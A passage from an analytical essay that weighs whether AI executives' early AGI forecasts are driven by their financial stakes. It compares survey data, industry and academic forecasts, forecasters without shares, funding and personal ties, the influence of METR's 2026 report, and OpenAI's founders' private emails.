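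The panel had answered a different question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, then asked each panelist what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow".

Example:

An economist thinks rapid progress by 2030 has a 5% chance. She also thinks about a quarter of her fellow panelists will call almost any progress "rapid", so she answers 25% rather than 5%.

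A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), made this criticism by pointing out that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. The institute reworded its report in December 2025 to give the figure as a share of the panel.

The critic also objected to the three descriptions. Even under "slow" progress, AI would be able to do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee and load dishwashers. The panel had no slower option, which the critic argued could lead people to treat substantial progress as the minimum and shift all their answers towards faster progress.

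One of the institute's report authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the "slow" level. The reply shows that someone who expected little progress had a valid answer to choose, but the descriptions may still have influenced other panelists. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of descriptions.

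Both flaws make the 23% a poor measure of how far leaders and experts disagree. The June 2026 medians are a better measure because they give dates for a defined kind of AGI.

### Industry compared with universities

Surveys that record where respondents work allow a more direct test of the incentive explanation. Industry researchers are more likely than academics to own shares in an AI company or depend on one for their salary. If financial exposure makes people sincerely expect AGI earlier, industry researchers should give earlier dates than academics, even anonymously. If leaders' early dates are purely strategic, the two groups should give similar dates.

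Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers in when they expected human-level AI. In a regression that held citations, conference and familiarity with AI safety constant, academics expected to wait about 9% longer. When age, region, question wording and several other factors were also held constant, the difference was about 19%. Either difference could easily have arisen by chance.

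The direction is consistent with the incentive explanation, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 19% difference runs from a wait 16% shorter than in industry to one 69% longer.

Example:

If industry researchers expected human-level AI in 35 years, the survey's best estimate for academics would be about 42 years, though its results would be compatible with anything from 30 to 59 years.

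A survey this size would probably have missed a moderate effect. It would have had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if academics expected to wait about 64% longer than industry researchers, or 57 years against 35. The result therefore doesn't rule out that working in industry affects forecasts, but it does count against an effect large enough to explain the leaders' dates. Leaders who expect AGI in two to five years expect to wait between a fifth and a twelfth as long as the researchers in the 2023 survey, and the gap between industry and university researchers in 2019 was nowhere near that large.

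Grace and colleagues don't give separate dates for industry and academia. But they looked up public information about 369 respondents, including where they worked, and checked whether these facts were associated with the respondents' views about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most were not. The exceptions they name are gender and the region where a person had studied, not workplace. This suggests a second null result, but without an estimate and its margin of error, readers can't tell how big a gap the check would have detected.

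People from industry were also less likely to take part. Their share of respondents was 61% of their share of nonrespondents. If they expect AGI earlier than academics do, the published date of 2047 is too late as a summary of the field, though probably not by much. For instance, if 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry, and industry researchers expected AGI ten years earlier than academics, correcting the imbalance would move the average by only about one year.

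In the survey, the median industry researcher gave advanced AI a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome for humanity, against 10% for the median academic. For an outcome that was good on balance, the figures were 30% and 25%. For an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, the median in both groups was 5%. Industry researchers were therefore slightly more hopeful about the benefits of their work but no less worried about disaster. Motivated belief could explain the extra hope, but so could selection, because people who expect AI to do good have more reason to help companies build it.

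#### Why an employer is a poor measure of a stake

Some people in industry, such as those who improve delivery routes for supermarkets, have almost no financial exposure to AGI. Others own unvested shares in companies that are trying to build it. A survey that puts both in the same group will understate any effect of the shares.

Example:

If one in ten industry researchers worked for a company whose value depends on AGI, and owning shares made them expect AGI ten years earlier than they otherwise would, the average industry forecast would be only one year earlier than the academic average. This assumes that the other nine hold the same views as academics. Zhang and colleagues' survey had almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

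Academics can have financial stakes too. A professor may advise a start-up, own Nvidia shares or hope that a laboratory will hire her. Her university may receive more money for AI research when the field looks promising. Such stakes would make academics more like industry researchers, so a survey would find a smaller gap between the two groups' forecasts even if money had a strong effect.

A gap between the forecasts of industry and university researchers would not prove that money had caused it. In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected AI that could do every task to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019, although it was not statistically significant under a stricter test that allowed for the number of factors they examined. Nobody has shown that people who studied in Asia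 have a larger financial stake in AI, and groups can evidently differ by a decade for reasons with no obvious connection to money, such as what their teachers and colleagues believed.

People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. If employees with similar financial stakes have very different timelines, the stakes can explain only part of why one person expects AGI earlier than another.

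Better data would not be hard to collect. A survey could ask people what share of their savings depends on AI companies, whether they have used unreleased models, and what date they would have given before they took their job. The first answer would measure financial exposure directly. The second would help separate the effect of exposure from that of inside information, and the third from that of earlier beliefs, although people may misremember what they used to think. If forecasts vary as much as they did in 2019, and the groups are similarly balanced, about 2,100 respondents would be enough to detect a 20% difference in expected waits, somewhat more than the 1,714 who answered the main question in 2023.

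### AGI specialists and other researchers

Predictions differ much more by what people work on than by who employs them. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, found that AGI specialists expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field did.

AI Impacts attributes at least part of these gaps to selection and treats each gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. It reasons that most other influences, such as wishful thinking or underestimating how long projects take, would also make specialists' dates earlier.

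The selection bias could be larger than the gap if expert knowledge makes specialists' dates later. For example, if selection made their dates 30 years earlier but their knowledge of the difficulties made them ten years later, the gap would be only 20 years. If specialists gave earlier dates entirely because they understood the subject better, there would be a gap but no bias. AI Impacts says "probably" because it accepts that expertise could work in either direction.

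The data are also sparse and probably old. They include only 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers, six by futurists and six by everyone else. The page has no date, but related pages by the same group date from 2015. If the comparison is about that old, it describes AGI research before OpenAI existed, when few people could have owned valuable shares in an AGI company.

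Even before there was much money in predicting early AGI, specialists seem to have expected it to arrive two decades sooner than their colleagues did. The large fortunes that came later can't have caused that gap, though some specialists already had other incentives, since they had careers and research grants to protect.

AGI specialists were also heavily represented in published surveys. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were of AGI researchers. The large 2019 and 2023 surveys reduce this problem by inviting authors from across the field. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would be able to do everything people do.

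Broad surveys have the opposite weakness, because many respondents have given the subject little thought. In the 2019 data, researchers who expected particular achievements early, such as AI writing a bestselling novel, did not tend to expect human-level AI early. Their long-range forecasts may have relied more on general impressions than on views about current progress. Experiments described earlier found more wishful thinking when the evidence was less certain, so this uncertainty could make academics as well as executives vulnerable to bias.

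### Predictions that stay 15 to 25 years away

Another explanation for early dates is that people are comfortable predicting AGI a certain number of years away, whether or not they have a financial stake in it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined past AI predictions in a 2015 paper. According to a review by Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The reviewers warn that this finding rests on limited data.

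Almost anyone, including someone who owns no shares in an AI company, could find it attractive to predict that AGI is 20 years away. That is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when the date arrives.

The large surveys only partly fit this pattern. Their 50% dates were about 45 years away in 2016, 41 in 2019 and 37 in 2022, all well beyond Armstrong and Sotala's range, before falling to 24 in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional medians in 2026 were also 24 years away for experts, and 21 for superforecasters. The similarity may be a coincidence, since these were different people answering different questions. But it is also possible that respondents who doubt the industry's claims are choosing a distance they find comfortable.

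AI leaders' predictions don't fit the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala described. In 2025 and 2026, most of these leaders expected AGI within five years, so the pattern can't explain why they chose such early dates. An executive who names a date that close will probably still be in the same job when that date comes.

### Leaders and four other groups in 2025

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a nonprofit that gives career advice, compared AI leaders with four other groups in March 2025. It estimated when each group thought there was a 25% chance of AGI:

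| Group | When they gave their views | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in a research tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The heads of AI companies gave the earliest date, as the incentive explanation predicts. But it was only six years earlier than the published researchers' date, which comes from Grace and colleagues' survey. This gap is much smaller than the 19 years between a leader's prediction of 2028 and the survey's 2047, because both groups' dates are for the same probability.

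The groups also gave their views at different times. The researchers answered more than a year before the leaders, when forecasts were changing quickly. Their 50% date became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. 80,000 Hours thought the researchers would probably have given earlier dates in 2025, which would have made the gap smaller still. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, so their 2047 date is weak evidence of what they would have predicted three years later.

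The leaders' figure is the least precise in the table. They use different definitions and seldom attach probabilities to their dates, so 2026 is an interpretation of what they said. 80,000 Hours lists their incentive to "hype" as a weakness of the forecast, along with selection effects and a history of excessive optimism. It also says they have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guessed that progress would be slower than they expected, but perhaps only by a few years.

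Metaculus is the best comparison with the leaders because both groups gave their predictions in the same month, and those predictions were only one year apart. Nearly 2,000 people have contributed to its AGI forecast. Some may own AI shares, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies could try to influence forecasting markets. But no forecaster on the site can raise much money by moving its average. If the forecasters are sincere, an intelligent outsider who isn't trying to raise money could arrive at nearly the same date as a chief executive.

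Metaculus forecasters and AI leaders may have given similar dates for rather different systems, because their definitions of AGI differ. The Metaculus question requires AI to control a robot, which the leaders' definitions usually don't. It doesn't require AI to manage long projects or make scientific discoveries, but some of the leaders' definitions do.

Amodei's dates and the Metaculus forecasters' also moved apart over the following year. By February 2026, the forecasters' 25% date had moved from 2027 to 2029, and their 50% date from 2031 to 2033. Amodei's dates moved by a year at most. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "by 2026 or 2027" at Davos in early 2025, and in January 2026 he gave one to two years, which means 2027 or 2028. He may have given too little weight to disappointing news because of his stake, or he may have seen encouraging results that the Metaculus forecasters hadn't.

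The four groups that don't run AI companies give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2027 to 2047. Part of this spread comes from when they answered, and some may come from how interested they are in AI. 80,000 Hours says Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety seem unusually interested in the subject, while the tournament's superforecasters knew less about it and gave by far the latest date. People who choose to spend their time on AI appear to expect AGI earlier than other skilled forecasters, even when they have no company to promote.

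## People without shares who also expect AGI

Some people who don't run AI companies expect AGI as early as the chief executives do, and several of them have resigned from such companies. If they have nothing to gain, then people can expect AGI soon without having a financial stake in it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon look like the clearest examples because each risked losing shares by the way he resigned from an AI company, but both still had shares in OpenAI after they left.

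### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and assess dangerous capabilities. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and threatened in its exit documents to take back vested shares from anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a May 2024 account. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* puts their value at about $2 million.

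He kept his shares, although people still describe him as having given them up. OpenAI let him keep them after a public outcry and complaints from employees, Sözcü reports. The company also wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it, Getahun reported for Business Insider.

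Kokotajlo may therefore still gain when investors expect AGI soon. For example, if he has sold nothing and the share price has risen fivefold since he left, his $2 million would have become $10 million. That is tiny compared with an Anthropic founder's stake, but it would be most of what his family owns.

His refusal is still informative, because he refused before he knew that OpenAI would back down. Someone who predicted early AGI to raise the value of his shares is unlikely to have risked all of them for the freedom to criticise the company. He had also published detailed forecasts of rapid progress in 2021, the year before OpenAI hired him, so his interest in the subject can't have come from the shares.

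### The AI Futures forecasts

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI. It forecasts several milestones, which readers often treat as one:

- Automated coder: AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
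- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI that can automate all white-collar work. This comes closest to AGI.

The group's dates have moved in both directions:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence around 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland's) |
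| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (50%, Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the authors), with a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The first row comes from *AI 2027*, a story-like scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI automates its own research. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year, not their median, a difference many readers had missed.

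By January 2026 the AI 2027 team expected things to take longer. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?") quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the team's scenario. The team was publicly associated with the year 2027, so it had an obvious reason not to announce this. Its decision to do so is modest evidence that its members report what they believe.

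In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies and the other on those companies' revenue.

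The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Later that month Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027".

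These dates are about as early as Amodei's range of 2027–28. Unlike most executives' dates, they come with probabilities and stated definitions.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who appeared on the podcast with Kokotajlo, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He puts the chance that AI will surpass human experts before 2029 by rapidly improving itself at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil expects AGI later than Kokotajlo, even though Erdil works for an AI company and Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit. Two people can't establish a pattern, but an employer's interests don't determine an employee's forecast.

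### Hinton, Bengio, Cotra and MIRI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He wrote on Twitter that month that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, though without much confidence. He had previously thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. His new range ran from 2028 to 2043, so it is compatible both with an executive who says 2028 and with a sceptic who says 2040.

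Hinton is an imperfect example of someone with no stake. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013, and he later invested in Cohere, which builds language models. He could also have kept any Alphabet shares he owned when he left Google.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had changed his mind too. Human-level AI had once seemed to him decades or even centuries away, but he now thought it could come within a few years or decades. That range covers almost every forecast in the dispute, so his statement does little to rule out bias in an executive who predicts AGI next year.

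Ajeya Cotra gave much more exact dates. In 2020, as a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she wrote a report estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the report's median as 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In November 2026 she said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration" of research, which is a claim about the current pace of research, not a new date for AGI.

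The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2021 that naming years was harmful to clear thinking. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the book gives no date. MIRI's leaders take AGI seriously and don't own an AI company, but their views can't confirm or contradict an executive's predicted date unless they give dates of their own.

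### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a mathematician, trained models at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic for four months. He resigned in September 2026, writing that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he left with none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

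He still has equity in OpenAI, though. Investors who came to expect AGI soon would probably pay more for shares in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in his forecasts. But he also accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

His dates are easy to mistake for AGI forecasts. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He gave no median or probability for AGI. His remark about the end of the decade describes what he says his colleagues believe could happen to humanity. A person could agree with it while giving AGI only a 10% chance by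 2030.

Coxon's account is perhaps more useful as evidence of what other people believe. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their alarm, but this does not necessarily mean that they expect AGI sooner than they say in public.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how he came to this view. At school he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the risk that AI could escape human control. OpenAI's GPT-3, released as he finished university in 2020, was his "'wow' moment". Both came before his first job at an AI company, but he had published little online, so there is no dated forecast from that time to compare with his present one.

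| Person | Forecast | Financial position |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026: AI fully automates AI research in 2027, slightly more likely than not | Runs a nonprofit, and kept his OpenAI shares when he left |
| Hinton | May 2023: AI surpasses people in 5 to 20 years (2028–43) | Sold a company to Google and invested in Cohere |
| Bengio | July 2023: human-level AI could come within a few years or decades | University professor who also runs a nonprofit |
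| Cotra | 2022: median of 2040 for AI that transforms the world | Nonprofit salary |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No year | Nonprofit salaries and a book |
| Coxon | September 2026: no date for AGI, but possible loss of control by the end of 2027 | No Anthropic shares, but equity in OpenAI |

### What a shareless forecaster can show

Some people who own no shares also expect AGI soon, so owning shares isn't necessary for the belief. This doesn't rule out an effect on the forecasts of people who do own shares, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't show that smoking is harmless.

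How much room remains for such an effect depends on the date the shareless person gives.

Example:

A chief executive says AGI will arrive in 2028. Three people know as much as he does and have nothing to gain.

The first says 2045, which is 17 years later than the AI leader's prediction, a gap that the leader's stake might explain. The second says 2031, which leaves a gap of three years. The third says "within decades", from which a listener can learn almost nothing about the effect of the leader's stake, because both 2030 and 2055 would fit.

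Cotra and Erdil both forecast 2040, which is similar to the first answer, though Cotra made her forecast four years ago. Bengio's forecast is similar to the third answer. Among the forecasts in this section, only the AI Futures Project's are close enough to the AI leaders' to leave almost no difference for financial stakes to explain, and they changed by about three years within a few months.

An executive whose forecast matches that of someone without shares could still be biased, because his stake may have moved him to a date that the other person reached for different reasons. Detecting this would require his own earlier forecasts.

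People also find these examples by looking for them, so the examples don't show how common the belief is. If 3% of 1,000 well-informed people without a stake expected AGI within five years, a list of those 30 could be persuasive even though it left out the other 970. Surveys such as those by Grace and colleagues are better evidence, because their organizers invite researchers without first asking their views.

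These cases count against a strong version of the incentive explanation, that the technical arguments for early AGI are so weak that only money could make anyone accept them. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth and still accepts those arguments, so his shares don't explain his belief, though he could be wrong.

### Salaries, grants and friends

People who own no shares can still be biased. A safety researcher's salary depends on donors who think AI is dangerous and close. If those donors came to expect AGI in 2080, many would give their money to something more urgent. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI would also lose much of her reputation if the danger turned out to be distant. In the studies of law students described earlier, arguing for one side biased the students' predictions even when they had no client and no fee.

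Some of the money comes from people who own parts of AI companies:

- The AI Futures Project's original team included Jonas Vollmer, who worked for the investment firm Macroscopic Ventures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, discloses that the firm made an early investment in Anthropic. Anthropic was then worth $60 billion, and its November listing valued it at about 25 times as much, though part of that increase came from selling new shares.
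- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employed Cotra when she wrote her 2020 report and has given money to MIRI. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021.
- LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, received early donations from Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn, who led the same Anthropic funding round in 2021.
- AI safety nonprofits helped to publicise Coxon's resignation. Hindustan Times reports that some of their funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers.

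Much larger sums could follow. If each of Anthropic's seven founders gave away 80% of a $17 billion stake, as they have pledged, the total would be about $95 billion. The recipients are not publicly known. If only 1% went to AI safety groups, they would share about $950 million, and that amount would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. A nonprofit hoping for such a grant therefore has a small financial interest in a company it may be criticising.

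Personal ties also connect people inside AI companies with people outside them. Three of the six members of Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went on to work for AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic for METR shortly before Coxon resigned. Coxon also went to parties in London with Logan Graham, who now tests Anthropic's models for threats to national security. Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, is married to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years and later joined Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

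Friendships can make a belief feel normal. Someone whose friends all expect AGI by 2030 may be embarrassed to say 2060, whether or not he owns shares in an AI company. Friends also share information, which could make his forecast more accurate. An outsider can't tell from the forecast alone whether it reflects social pressure or better information.

Those who defend the safety researchers reply that the sums are far too small to compare with a founder's.

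Example:

If her donors lost interest in AGI, a nonprofit researcher who earns $200,000 a year would be out of work for a year and lose that year's salary.

The Anthropic founder in the earlier example would lose $5.3 billion if investors expected AGI seven years later, about 26,500 times as much.

The reply is strong on both the direction and the size of the incentive. A researcher who could get a job at an AI company would probably earn much more there, so someone who wanted to profit from early AGI would do better to work for the company than to criticise it. But as with the sceptics' incomes, a smaller sum may still put more pressure on a person.

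The donors' behavior also fits poorly with a plan to sell shares. Macroscopic Ventures and Moskovitz would gain if people expected AGI soon, but the people they work with or fund often want governments to slow AI companies down. Marcus answers that warnings of doom have given the companies free publicity. The warnings may have had that effect, but this doesn't show that anyone paid for them for that purpose.

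The other reply is that many of these people formed their views before there was much money to be had. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000. In about the same year, Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. This reply works best for people whose dates have stayed roughly the same. In 2023, when AI companies were already worth a great deal, Hinton and Bengio moved their dates much earlier. They had an obvious non-financial reason, since ChatGPT had just been released and had surprised almost everyone in the field.

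### Whether these opinions are independent

As with the leaders' forecasts, agreement is weaker evidence when people rely on the same sources. If forecasters' errors are correlated, the average of *n* forecasts is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

Example:

If six safety researchers each typically miss the true date by six years, and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically miss by about two and a half years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will typically miss by about five and a half years, and the six together provide only as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

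Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasters, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Some of the groups share members. 80,000 Hours points out that Lifland, who helps write the AI Futures forecasts, is also a leader of Samotsvety, so a reader who treats the two as separate sources counts him twice. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and other members of OpenAI's safety team left, and he sought advice from people in AI safety before announcing his own resignation.

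The forecasters also share methods. Cotra's 2020 report compared the computing power needed to train AI with that of the human brain. The researcher Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch later built models that used her method to estimate how much computing AGI would need. Both added an important effect she had left out, the speed-up when AI starts to do AI research. But an error in the part they share with her report would affect all three.

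Some forecasters take the companies' word into account. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that AI company researchers it respected kept saying that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the project itself expected. It didn't put much weight on this, because many other researchers had longer timelines, but said that "it does count for something". If money has biased those company researchers, a little of that bias has passed into the nonprofit's forecast, and using the forecast to confirm the companies' dates would be partly circular.

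#### One report in November 2026

Events in November 2026 showed clearly how these forecasts depend on one another. METR, which had special access to Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project published its new dates five days later and called METR's report the biggest reason for them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he also updated strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covers further reactions by Patel and by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Within a few weeks, several people had announced earlier dates, but largely because of one investigation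 at one company.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also limited what the public could see by redacting METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A company may have good security reasons to redact such details, but outsiders would need them to judge how long the acceleration could last.

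Even so, the episode supports the idea that inside information explains some of the leaders' early dates, because several outsiders moved towards those dates after METR showed them part of that information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, argued that they should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same pace of work in public. He thought outsiders had trusted the companies' statements too little. Most of the people who moved already expected AGI fairly soon, so a similar shift among economists or the superforecasters who gave dates in the 2040s would be stronger evidence.

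The shared evidence could also be misleading. METR's best-known chart measures AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many forecasts of very rapid progress rest on this one measure, and that it exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google, where real research is messier than test problems. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

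Naam praises the forecasters' honesty and intelligence, and his objection is not about their finances. If he is right, people with and without shares could all have predicted AGI too early because they trusted the same chart. His figures don't establish what is happening at Anthropic, which had not released comparable data. METR's November report also used evidence from inside the company, in addition to benchmark scores.

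People can read the same evidence and still disagree. Mowshowitz covered METR's report in detail and still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not by much. Erdil, speaking three weeks after the report came out, kept his median forecast for full automation at 2040 because he doubts that AI can improve itself quickly without much more computing power and data.

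## Private messages, internal remarks and legal filings

If AI leaders give early AGI dates for strategic reasons, their private messages and legal filings should contain later dates, or at least more doubt. Leaders who believe their own predictions should say much the same thing in public and in private, even if money has biased their beliefs.

Public and private statements are only comparable if they are about the same thing and date from about the same time. Hassabis moved the later end of his range for AGI's arrival by about six years in ten months, so a difference between an old email and a new interview may only show that the writer changed his mind.

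### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of the founders' private messages on the public record. Musk included some in his complaint, OpenAI published others to defend itself, and the court unsealed more before the trial. The best-known ones date from 2015 to 2018.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". When OpenAI launched that December, it told the public that human-level AI's arrival was hard to predict. The email is more urgent than the announcement, but it gives no date.

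The founders were still vague about timing two years later. In July 2017 Brockman set out a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, with question marks in place of a year. OpenAI's public charter of April 2018 called the timeline to AGI uncertain. These private and public statements about timing roughly match.

A quarrel in September 2017 is better evidence of what the founders believed. Musk wanted control of the planned for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and in the same email asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman had risked losing a major donor over who would control a system that nobody had built. They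 probably would have avoided that argument if AGI had been only a slogan to them, although Musk was also asking for most of the shares, which gave them an ordinary reason to resist.

#### Where their public and private words differed

The founders did sometimes say one thing in public and another in private, but about money and openness:

- Funding: In November 2015 Musk advised announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced the $1 billion. It later said that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.
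- Openness: In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".
- Personal wealth: In 2017, while the founders discussed a for-profit company, Brockman asked in his private diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

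These examples make it easier to believe that the same people would choose an AGI date for the effect it would have. So does Sutskever's testimony. In 2023 he wrote a memo for OpenAI's board that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, mostly in his dealings with colleagues. But none of this evidence concerns AGI forecasts, and someone who misleads colleagues about their jobs may still say what he really thinks about technology.

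Brockman's diary entry is the clearest private evidence that a founder was thinking about his own fortune while planning to build AGI. His stake is now worth nearly 30 times the sum he named. The entry establishes a motive, but establishing an effect on his timeline would require diary entries about when he expected AGI, from before and after he had the stake.

#### Emails can be pitches too

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk, who was very rich and already feared Google's AI, to ask for his help. Early in 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google, and proposed attaching it to Tesla, which he ran. Both men were trying to persuade the people they were writing to, so their messages are not a neutral record of their beliefs. Brockman's diary is the most useful document of its kind in the case because a diary isn't written to persuade someone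 else.

Lawyers on each side also chose the messages the public saw first, picking those that helped their case. Neither side needed to prove when AGI would arrive, so neither had much reason to look for messages about it.

The larger problem is that the founders' messages date from 2015 to 2018, when they had almost none of the wealth they have now. The messages can't show whether Altman believed his August 2026 forecast that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of the year.

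### Remarks inside Meta and Anthropic

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. A year earlier he had told investors that superintelligence was "in sight".

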